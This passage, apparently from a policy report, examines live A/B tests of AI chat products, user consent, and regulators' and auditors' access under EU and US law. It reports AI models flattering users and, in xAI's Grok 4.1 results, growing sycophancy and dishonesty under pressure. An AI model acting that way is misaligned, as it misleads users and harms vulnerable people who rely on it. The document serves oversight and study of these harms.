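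Retention does not decide every launch at OpenAI. In August 2025, the company replaced its default model with GPT-5, which was less validating, even though some users found it cold. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A stronger defence of live tests is that providers would know less before a launch without them, since in-house tests miss some faults. The April 2025 test is an exception, because without it the testers' doubts might have prevailed. But the problem was that the test did not measure sycophancy, which is a reason to improve live tests rather than abandon them.

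### What to ask for

A reviewer should ask the provider for seven things. Whether the provider has to supply them depends on the law and on any agreement with the reviewer.

| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The variants, including the control and any that lost | The provider may have tested an earlier build than the one it launched, and the best of several variants usually owes part of its lead to luck |
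| The number of users in each group | It determines which harms the test could have detected |
| The duration | Users may enjoy a change for a week and tire of it later |
| The measures chosen beforehand | With 20 independent measures and a change that does nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant improvement |
| The stopping rule | Checking ten times and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19% |
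| The harms counted, and how | "No increase" means little if nobody looked or the groups were small |
| Results for subgroups | An average can rise while a minority suffers |

An average can hide a large drop in a small group. If satisfaction rises by 1 point for 99% of users and falls by 20 points for the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.8 points. The groups for which it is worth requesting separate results depend on the product, but for a chatbot they should include teenagers, the heaviest users and people who have shown signs of distress.

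Companies have published several of these details without obvious difficulty. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a month-long test of a recommendation system on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Each group received 1% of traffic, and the test covered the most active third of users, so readers can tell that the result may not apply to occasional shoppers. Chai published its rule for how long to run short tests. They lasted 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. Because the rule depends on the amount of data and not on the result, it doesn't inflate the false alarm rate.

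xAI's 64.78% does less well. The number of comparisons is actually the smaller problem, since even 1,000 independent ones would give a margin of error of only 3 points. The bigger problems are that the test used "preliminary" builds, that the announcement doesn't name the older model, and that it reports no harms from the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, has some relevant offline results. In a test where the user suggests a wrong answer, Grok 4 was sycophantic 7% of the time. The two versions of Grok 4.1 were sycophantic 19% and 23% of the time. On questions that put pressure on the model to lie, its dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 49% in one version and 46% in the other.

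According to the card, training reduced both problems, presumably compared with Grok 4.1 before that training, but both were still worse than in Grok 4. A reviewer who read only the announcement would have missed that sycophancy had nearly tripled, seven months after OpenAI withdrew an update because of the same behaviour. The increase doesn't prove that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic. In its April 2026 report on Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) said that it now lowers the model's reward during training when another model rates a response as harmful in ways such as sycophancy.

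## Judging when a live test needs users' consent

A provider can design a live test well and count the right harms but still treat participants badly, because most of them never learn that they took part. Lawyers and researchers argued about this long before chat models existed, mostly over a week-long experiment on Facebook.

### Facebook and LinkedIn

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the list of friends' posts that people see when they open the site, for 689,003 users to find out whether other people's emotions affect what users write. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that Facebook's software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of disappearing whenever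 the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's account number. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants who posted anything wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was one fewer positive word for every five people.

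The average effect was tiny, which is some comfort, but Facebook did not know this until afterwards. Word counts are also a crude measure of mood, and an average can hide stronger reactions in a few people. The only eligibility condition in the paper is that people used Facebook in English, so the participants presumably included teenagers and people with depression.

According to the paper, participants had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Facebook did not add the word "research" to that policy until four months after the experiment. After an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

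US law generally did not require Facebook to do more. The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on human research, usually requires informed consent and approval by an institutional review board, which checks studies for ethical problems. But it covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and Facebook was a private company using its own money. Two of the researchers had been at Cornell University, whose board decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A university planning the same study by itself would typically have needed both consent and approval.

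*The Facebook study and the Common Rule* names President Bill Clinton among those who had long wanted to close this gap by extending the rules to all research on people. The prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, particularly as most of the extra studies would carry little risk. That is a good reason to exempt low-risk studies but a poor reason to exempt companies, which can run risky studies as easily as universities can.

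Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argued that experiments without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. One of Grimmelmann's examples was OkCupid, a dating site that told some users they were a good match when its algorithm predicted the opposite. Leslie Meltzer Henry, a law professor, made a similar case, summarised in Drexel University's *Leslie Meltzer Henry Calls for Regulatory Safeguards to Protect Social Media Users*. Henry wanted people to be able to leave a study at will, and reviewers with no stake in the company to assess the study before it began.

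Grimmelmann also read a Maryland law as extending the Common Rule to private companies. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* called that reading suspect and reported Facebook's view that the law did not apply to it. Taken literally, the reading would make much ordinary product research illegal in Maryland without a review board's approval, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

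LinkedIn later ran a much bigger experiment that had nothing to do with emotions. Over five years, it randomly varied the "People You May Know" suggestions shown to more than 20 million users, so that some saw more weak ties (people with whom they shared few contacts) and others saw more strong ones. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, Science, 2022) found that moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most.

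Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, so LinkedIn did not knowingly give anyone the worse suggestions. But the test affected people's chances of finding work without their knowledge, and missing a job offer is a much bigger loss than writing a slightly gloomier status update.

### Whether testing a change is worse than imposing it

A company does not normally ask users' permission to give them all version A, or to give them all version B. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, argued that it often shouldn't need permission to give half of them A and half B either. Each user gets a version the company could have imposed anyway, and the company learns which is better.

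Pearson, an education company, briefly gave some schools software with encouraging messages and others software without them. The test drew public criticism, although probably nobody would have minded if Pearson had encouraged every student. The students who received no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and given everyone the worse version.

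Meyer and colleagues then tested how common this reaction is, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors how to prevent infections. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director put them up on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, badges scored 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

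The researchers also analysed participants' written comments in four of the experiments. Of those who read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although the stories about policies didn't mention consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, thought these comparisons were misleading. Suppose 30% of people can't digest dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert is a problem for 30% of people, and so is serving everyone a peanut dessert. But an experiment that gives each person one or the other at random is a problem for 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The right approach is therefore to compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like least.

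Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this by pairing answers from different people. They used a new survey of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's ratings of the two policies tend to match. Across seven scenarios, the experiments received an average rating of 3.48 and the less popular policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They rejected the hospital scenario for a separate reason, which was that only in the experiment does the director have two ways of preventing deadly infections and give each patient just one, without explaining why.

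*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) found in six studies that when people accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had each of 1,955 participants rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test below their own least favourite policy. Dietvorst and colleagues had criticised two of those four, the hospital and drug scenarios, so the results on genetic testing and retirement savings are more persuasive. Across all five scenarios, 24% of participants objected to the test while accepting both policies. When participants ranked the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first. Some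 people therefore do seem to dislike experiments as such, but many others prefer a test to either untested policy.

These surveys measure what people find appropriate, not what a company owes them. Still, both camps' arguments suggest that an auditor can start by asking whether each variant would be acceptable if every user had it. LinkedIn's test passes, but OkCupid's fails because a dating site should not lie to its users about their matches. Facebook might conceivably have given everyone a feed with fewer negative posts, but it is hard to imagine the company launching one with fewer positive posts.

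The length limit imposed on all Claude Code users in April 2026 offers some support for Meyer and colleagues, because testing it on 1% of users without their consent would have affected far fewer people.

However, their argument overlooks that a test and a launch differ in how much people can find out, as well as in how many people get the change. When OpenAI gave everyone the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, users compared their experiences, mocked the model and got it withdrawn within days. People who had received the same model in the earlier A/B test could not have done this, because they had no reason to think that their ChatGPT differed from anyone else's. A test can be worse than a launch because it is secret, not because it assigns people at random. For many tests, then, telling users about the test may matter more than asking for their consent.

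### The DETOUR Act

The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, proposed by a group of US senators, would have required both consent and review. It would have applied to companies whose online services have more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period, a figure ChatGPT easily exceeds.

The bill would have barred these companies from dividing users into groups for certain kinds of research without each person's express consent. Accepting the terms of service would not have counted as consent, and users under 17 could not have given it, so companies could not have included them. Companies would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, and let them leave. Each company would also have needed a review board with the power to reject studies. The company would have appointed the board itself, but the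 Federal Trade Commission would have written rules to protect the board's independence.

None of this became law. Senator Mark Warner introduced earlier bills against manipulative design in 2019 and 2021, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on 'dark patterns'*. The 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act* (2023).

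The bill would have been a poor fit for chat models anyway, because its coverage depended on what the designers intended. It applied only to research with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". Facebook's experiment meets that definition, but LinkedIn's does not, despite its effect on people's careers. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o would probably not have been covered either, since there is no sign that OpenAI set out to change anyone's feelings, and the worst documented effects of that update were unintended.

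An earlier version had the opposite problem. According to the official summary of the House bill, reproduced in ProPublica's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021), companies would have needed informed consent to study the behaviour of subsets of users. Read literally, this covers nearly every A/B test, including one comparing two shades of blue. Neither version sorted tests by how much harm they might do.

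### Two tests on Claude's customers

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude writes out what it intends to do before it changes any files, so that the programmer can correct it. In March 2026, a paying user objected in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026) that Anthropic had been testing changes to this feature on users without telling them. The post reached Hacker News on 14 March. An Anthropic engineer then explained publicly that the company had limited plans to 40 lines for a few thousand users, and that the test was over.

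Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about what was wrong with it. One wrote that A/B testing was not "an inherent evil", but that greatly reducing a model's effectiveness for a test was unacceptable. Another thought that language models were a special case because their results are already so hard to reproduce.

There is no public evidence that the 40-line plans led to worse code, and a short plan might be easier to check. The user's complaint was still valid, because programmers rely on the plan to catch mistakes before they happen. If it suddenly becomes much less detailed, a programmer may spend hours searching the project or settings for a cause that isn't there, which a one-line notice would have prevented.

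Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for everyone on 4 March, so many of the people with short plans were getting a model that reasoned less. They could not have separated the two effects, and outsiders comparing their complaints with other users' would have struggled to do so.

Anthropic could have run the test on volunteers without losing much. The earlier calculation for the April length limit showed that about 2,900 tasks in each group are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Three thousand volunteers in each group would supply that many if they did one task each, and most programmers do several a day. Anthropic could still have assigned the volunteers to groups at random, which would have kept the comparison fair. The volunteers might have been more patient or more expert than typical users, making the result less general, but that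 seems acceptable for a question about the length of plans.

The following month, Anthropic tested changing who had access to Claude Code. On 21 April, its pricing pages stopped listing the tool as part of the $20-a-month Pro plan (Zitron, 2026, *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*). The pages showed it only in the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reported that Anthropic had also removed "Pro" from the title of a help page called "Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max plan".

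Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said this was a small test on about 2% of new individual subscribers and did not affect existing subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, did not believe the figure at first because everyone Willison asked could see the new prices. Anthropic restored the pages within hours. Avasare then said that changing the public pages had been a mistake, which suggests that the test on the 2% continued.

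This test was fairer than the test of plan mode in one respect. New customers who see what a subscription includes can decide not to buy it, whereas the programmers with short plans had already paid and didn't know that anything had changed. The test also didn't affect existing subscribers. But a new customer in the 2% couldn't have known that most people were getting more for the same $20, and might otherwise have waited.

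The people outside the test had a different problem, because Anthropic had in effect told everyone about a change that applied to almost nobody. Willison, who teaches journalists to use Claude Code, spent an hour trying to find out what had happened and wondered whether to switch to OpenAI's rival tool. A clear announcement of the test, with its size and end date, would have prevented both problems.

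### A trial that asked first

OpenAI has shown that it can study sensitive effects with people's consent. All 981 participants in its 2025 trial with the MIT Media Lab had agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or a free choice of topic). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

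The trial could therefore measure effects that an ordinary A/B test cannot, such as whether someone feels lonelier. Return visits and thumbs-up ratings don't show this. A provider can hardly find out without asking, and the trial's volunteers had agreed to answer.

Relying on consent also limited what the trial could detect. Its 981 participants were split into nine groups of about 109, which is enough to detect a common effect but not a rare one. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment, only one or two people in the whole trial would show it. People in acute distress are also unlikely to sign up for a month of questionnaires. So a trial of this size that relies on consent can show whether a more engaging voice is bad for most people, but it can't rule out serious harm to a few.

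### What users have agreed to

Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have never consented to a test in the way those 981 did. They have accepted terms of service that let the provider change the product, and Facebook's researchers relied on much the same kind of acceptance. A user who accepts such terms learns that the product may change, but not that she may get a different version than her colleague does this week, or that the provider will measure how she responds.

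In 2025, all three products had a setting to keep a user's chats out of model training. Opting out of training did not take the account out of A/B tests, because a provider can change a user's system prompt and count return visits without training on the conversation. A user who has opted out of training could easily believe that she has opted out of experiments too.

Unlike other live tests, side-by-side comparisons are visible to users. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a forum user asked OpenAI to let people turn them off. The user had also asked GPT-4o for its opinion, and it replied that other industries pay their focus groups and called the practice exploitative. This is weak support because GPT-4o tends to agree with users, but the request was reasonable. A comparison that interrupts someone's work is a small imposition, and a setting to turn it off would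 remove most of the objection.

A general opt-out from tests would be simple to build. The software that assigns accounts to variants already checks targeting rules first, so a provider could add a rule that excludes anyone who has opted out. These users would still receive changes once the provider launched them to everyone. The provider would lose some data, and its tests would no longer represent those users. The loss would be small if only a few per cent of users opted out, which seems likely for a setting that most people never open.

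An auditor would also benefit, because she could run the same questions on accounts with tests turned on and off. A difference between the two groups would point to a live experiment. She would have to test both groups, though, because accounts with tests turned off would no longer show what most people get.

### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act

European law requires consent for some live tests of AI. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets companies test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. Systems are high-risk under the Act if they are meant, for example, to screen job applicants, grade students or decide who gets a loan. The company must first get the national authority to approve its test plan. It must also register the test, protect vulnerable participants, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may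 last six months and be extended once for six more.

Article 61 sets out what consent means in such a test. The company has to tell participants, before they join:

- what the test is for, and what inconvenience it may cause
- how long it will last and under what conditions
- that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason
- how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded
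- the test's registration number and whom to contact.

Participants must agree freely, and the company must keep a dated record of their consent and give them a copy. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

Ordinary tests of chat products mostly fall outside these rules. A general chatbot does not become a high-risk system just because a user asks it for career advice. The two articles also concern systems that are not yet on the market, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are already on the market. If a provider used its chat model to build a tool for ranking job applicants and tested it on real applicants before release, Article 60 would probably apply.

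Under these articles, job applicants have a right to be asked before a trial version of a recruitment tool handles their application, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a divorce has no such right when the provider tries out a more affectionate version. Protecting the applicant makes sense because they may lose a job, but the chatbot user may have as much at stake. Article 61 is still a useful model for chatbot tests, because a provider could put the same five pieces of information on one screen.

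### Matching consent to the test

Asking users to consent to every test would be impractical, but perhaps less so than it sounds. Suppose a provider runs 200 tests a year and each includes 5% of accounts (the numbers are invented). The average account would be in ten tests a year, fewer than one a month. If only one test in ten is serious enough to need consent, and the provider invites 5% of accounts to each, the average user would get one request a year.

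It is hard to decide which tests those are. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a guide for health researchers, describes the risk of A/B tests as usually minimal, but treats the lack of consent as more serious when the topic is sensitive or the test involves deception or manipulation. For chat models, an auditor could consider how bad the likely harm is, whether vulnerable people are exposed, whether the provider can undo the effects, and whether people have paid for the product and depend on it for their work. The table applies these criteria to three changes.

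| | New layout | Instruction to give shorter answers | Warmer personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A few minutes' confusion | Missing steps or warnings | Flattery, dependence, support for false beliefs |
| Vulnerable people | Few, mainly those who use screen readers | Those with medical or legal problems | Those who are lonely, distressed or young |
| Can the provider undo it? | Yes | It can restore the instruction but not repair users' work | It can restore the personality, but attachments and decisions may last |
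| Paid professional reliance | Low | High, especially among programmers | Low for most work |
| What the provider owes users | A general statement that it runs tests | A notice during the test and a way out | Outside review and consent |

**The layout change** needs no individual consent. People routinely adapt to new menus, and a notice about each one would train users to ignore notices. The provider should still record which accounts had the new layout, because a menu can affect which model a user gets.

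**The shorter answers** are harder to judge because their effect depends on the task. Someone who asks for a recipe may welcome a short reply, but a programmer who gets a short plan may approve a mistake, and the faulty code will still be there after the test ends. For most users, a visible notice with a button to return to the normal version seems proportionate. It would let people who depend on the product protect themselves without a consent form. Before testing a strict limit on a paid professional tool, such as a 40-line cap on plans, the provider should ask for volunteers, since it needs so few.

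Notifying users and letting them switch back can bias the results. People who know that their answers are shorter may look for faults, and those who switch back will tend to be the ones who dislike the change. The provider can reduce the first problem by showing both groups the same notice, saying that answers may differ in length for the next two weeks. It can deal with the second by counting everyone in the group they started in, even if they switched back. Medical researchers analyse trials this way for the same reason.

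**The warmer personality** deserves the most caution, although users would probably like it best. Testers liked OpenAI's flattering update, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether users would have agreed to a change's other effects. People who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also have trouble noticing it, and an opt-out button will not help those who want to stay in the test.

Here the provider should recruit adults who agree to a trial of a different conversational style, and have people outside the product team review the plan. The invitation need not disclose which group gets the warmer version, as long as the provider explains it afterwards. Such a trial can be large enough to detect some of the harm. By the earlier calculation, two groups of about 16,000 people each are enough to detect a doubling of heightened emotional attachment, if volunteers start at the same rate as other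 users. Together they would be one in every 28,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI has already promised to use volunteers in some cases before a launch, so this would not require a new policy.

Volunteers will not be enough to detect the rarest harms, because the test would need millions of them and no provider is likely to persuade that many to sign up. Meyer and colleagues' argument again has some force here, because a provider that skips the test will give the new personality to everyone without knowing whether it is safe.

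But a personality that is too risky to try on 1% of users without asking them is also too risky to launch to all of them without asking. After a successful trial with volunteers, the provider should therefore announce the change, release it gradually to adults, and let anyone keep the old personality while the provider counts the serious cases. Users who received the new version would know they had it and could complain together.

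## Obtaining the access that oversight needs

Providers already hold most of the information that auditors lack. The software that assigns accounts to variants usually records which account got which variant and when, and the teams that run live tests have the results. An auditor rarely needs all of this, and a provider will find a narrow request harder to refuse.

### Seven things to ask for

The table starts with the request that reveals least about the provider and its users.

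| Request | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change log | Did the product change between two tests? | Competitors learn what the provider is working on, and attackers learn about new safeguards |
| Variant identifier with each answer | Did two accounts have the same version? | A detailed identifier can single out a user |
| API that reproduces the app | How often does the app do this over thousands of questions? | Attackers can automate their attempts too |
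| Test accounts with known assignment | What does this variant do? | Auditors see unreleased features, and the provider knows who they are |
| Retained snapshots | Can someone repeat the result later? | The provider has to secure old versions with known faults |
| Register of live tests | What is the provider testing, and on whom? | Competitors see product plans, and participants may change their behaviour |
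| Assignment and outcome records | What happened to the people who got the variant? | Researchers may see users' private lives |

A change log should give the date of each rollout stage and the share of accounts that had the change at that stage. With only the start date, an auditor who tested three days later can't tell whether the change had reached 1% of accounts or nearly all of them. For a new safety classifier, the provider could publish the date immediately and the description a few weeks later, when attackers would gain less from it.

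With a variant identifier, a short code for the version that wrote an answer, an auditor could immediately identify a version that would otherwise take hundreds of questions to identify. But a single code covering every test in the product would threaten privacy. If twenty overlapping tests produce about a million versions, only about 860 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would share each code on average. In a study of 300 people, probably no two would have the same one. If a participant had posted a screenshot showing the code, someone could match it to that person's supposedly anonymous transcript.

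The provider can avoid much of this by leaving out tests of buttons and prices. It could also use separate codes for the model, system prompt, safety classifier and router, and let people who donate chats remove the ones a study doesn't need. Separate codes are also more useful to the auditor, because if two accounts differ only in the system prompt code, she knows which layer to investigate. She still has to trust the provider to supply accurate codes.

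An API that reproduces the app would apply the app's system prompt, router and classifiers to each request. The provider could do this on its servers without revealing the prompt. Ideally, the auditor could also specify a variant in her request. She should still put a few dozen questions to the app itself, because the API and the app can differ even when the provider intends them to match. Rate limits and identity checks would deter attackers and competitors.

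Test accounts with known group assignments need no new technology, since providers' software already lets staff place an account in a group by hand. Retaining snapshots is harder, because reproducing a result from the app requires the old prompt, classifier and router settings as well as the weights. Storing the weights is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte drive. Running an old model is expensive, so the provider could load it only when an auditor asks, without making it available to the public.

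A register of live tests would list each test's dates, exposure share, eligible users, measures and stopping rule. An auditor could use it to plan how many accounts she needs and where. If a variant is listed as going to 2% of users in Germany, she needs 149 German accounts for a 95% chance that at least one receives it, and she needs no accounts in other countries. The register would also include tests that providers never mentioned elsewhere. Providers would object to publishing their plans, but they could file each entry with a regulator when the test starts and publish it when the test ends.

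Assignment and outcome records are the most sensitive source in the table and the only one that can show whether a variant caused a rare harm. Researchers could analyse them on a secure computer that the provider or a third party runs, and take away only totals, leaving out groups of fewer than ten people. Individual users need much less access. Someone who believes a chatbot worsened a crisis in March could ask which variants their account had that month. In Europe, the GDPR probably already entitles people to this information, because it concerns an identifiable person's account.

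### Why auditors should not be exempt from tests

A provider might offer to keep an auditor's accounts out of all live tests. Nothing would then change halfway through the audit, and a colleague with another exempt account would get the same results, but those results would describe a product that many people don't have. In the earlier example of twenty tests that each reach 5% of accounts, only about 36% of users would have the version the auditor saw.

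Suppose the default product gives dangerous advice in 2% of relevant conversations, and a variant served to 5% of users does so in 20% (the numbers are invented). The true rate across all users is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. Auditors would measure about 2% on every exempt account, and would miss about a third of the dangerous answers.

Random assignment with disclosure afterwards can avoid this:

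1. The provider assigns the auditor's accounts to variants with the same software it uses for everyone else.
2. Before testing starts, it gives a third party a sealed copy of the assignments, or publishes a hash of them, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor runs her questions, grades the answers and hands in the results.
4. The provider reveals which variant each account had on each day.
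5. The auditor calculates a result for each variant, and then an average weighted by the share of users who had it.

The auditor doesn't know which accounts have the variant while she grades, so she can't grade the variant more harshly. In the example, about 15 of 300 accounts would have the variant. If she needs a more precise figure for the variant, the provider could randomly assign it to half of her accounts, and the weighting in step 5 would still produce the right average.

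The provider could still treat the auditor's accounts specially, regardless of what the sealed list shows, so she also needs some recruited users' accounts as a check. Exempt accounts remain useful as a control group.

### What the law reaches in December 2026

Most of the recent AI laws cover models that a company is about to release, and fewer cover variants that some users get months after release.

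| Law or power | Does it reach variants served after launch? | Who gets the information? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes for ChatGPT's search function, from January 2027; ordinary chat is disputed | The European Commission, Ireland's regulator, auditors and approved researchers |
| EU AI Act's Code of Practice | Only if the change materially affects a severe risk | The EU's AI Office and selected evaluators |
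| California's SB 53 | Only if the model is "substantially modified" | Mostly the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California, from January 2027 | The public and the state |
| US Federal Trade Commission's demands | Yes, if the agency asks | The agency |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Apparently not | The US government |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act offers researchers the best route to live-test results. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties begin four months after the formal notice, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this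 tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The designation does not cover the Claude or Gemini apps.

It may not cover most of ChatGPT either. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but people also use the chatbot without searching the web. Drawing on a Politico report, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is still open. The Act requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one.

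Researchers have a good case for getting data on live tests of parts that ChatGPT uses both with and without a web search. If OpenAI changes a system prompt used for both, the change affects search answers too. The case is weaker for tests of a feature that works only in ordinary conversation, such as a new voice for role-play.

Under the Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms and databases, and order it to retain documents. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 1% for giving misleading information. According to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant article, the Commission or the regulator in a company's home country can also require the company to explain how it tests its algorithms. Either could therefore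 ask for nearly everything in the list of seven requests.

OpenAI will have to assess risks every year, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act sets no minimum number of users for "deploying", so OpenAI could hardly argue that a much warmer personality needs no assessment because only 2% of users will get it. But it could argue that the impact isn't critical, and OpenAI makes that judgement first.

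The provider must also undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors must have access to "all relevant data and premises", and their report must explain anything they couldn't check. The provider pays them, but their fee can't depend on the result. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned of "audit-washing", using a weak audit to make a company's practices look legitimate. They recommended breaking each broad risk into scenarios that name the person affected, the harm and the part of the product involved. For a chat product, the scenario should also name the variants. Otherwise an auditor could test the default version thoroughly and never examine a two-week trial that ended six months earlier.

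Outside researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, lists examples of the data they can request, including "the results of A/B tests" on new features before deployment and change logs for content moderation systems.

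The phrase "before deployment" may not cover staged rollouts, since a provider may consider a feature deployed once the first 1% of users have it. But the list only gives examples, and it appears in the regulation's introductory recitals rather than in its binding articles, so a researcher can still ask for rollout data if she explains why the study needs it. Providers must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but she can also request data that isn't listed.

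A company can ask the regulator to amend a request, but under the rules, commercial considerations are not automatically grounds for refusal. The regulator might instead require the researcher to work on a secure computer. Specific requests have a better chance. A researcher studying flattery could ask for every system-prompt test that affected search answers in the EU between February and April 2027, with its dates, exposure share, measures and results by age group. Asking for "all experiments" would invite a long argument about whether the request was necessary.

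Researchers without vetted status, including some at non-profit organisations, have a right only to publicly accessible data. That covers millions of posts on a social network but much less on ChatGPT, which writes its answers to one person at a time. The Commission showed that it takes researcher access seriously in a case that led to a €120 million fine for the social network X. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how the Commission interpreted these rights in that case.

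Researchers can also check some duties without the company's help. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a simulated teenager and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos. The DSA forbids targeting formal advertisements at teenagers' interests, and TikTok did not appear to do so. But it did match influencers' promotions, which fall outside the Act's definition of an advertisement, to the teenagers' interests. This matching was five to eight times as strong as the matching of formal advertisements to adults' interests.

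That audit found a gap in the law that TikTok's compliance records might not have shown. However, six accounts have only a 26% chance of including one that receives a variant shown to 5% of users, so the researchers could not have known whether TikTok was testing something different on other teenagers.

### The AI Act's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. They must update the report if a change materially undermines its conclusions, and if the change is deliberate, they must update the report before making it. More training, new tools and longer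 reasoning can all require an update.

The Code therefore extends beyond the first release, but a modest change to the system prompt would rarely qualify. Abraham and Bucknall point out that European rules use terms such as "material change" without tying them to a measurable change in behaviour. The Commission's guidelines do set a numerical threshold for modified models, but it is based on the computing power used to modify them. A new system prompt involves no training, so it could never reach that threshold, whatever its effect on users.

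Signatories also promise free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators after launch. The evaluators should get the most capable versions on the market and versions with the fewest safeguards. These are sensible choices for testing how dangerous a model could be, but they are less useful for finding out what an ordinary user got on a given day, because the evaluators don't see the router, the classifiers or the variants in the app.

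### American laws and demands

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a company must publish a report on each new frontier model, and each "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when releasing it. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must publish how they decide what counts. An auditor who finds a change to a model can therefore check it against the developer's own rule.

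The law's definition of deployment excludes giving people a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a provider could argue that a live A/B test isn't deployment. That argument is weak when millions of people are using the product for their own purposes, but no court has settled the question.

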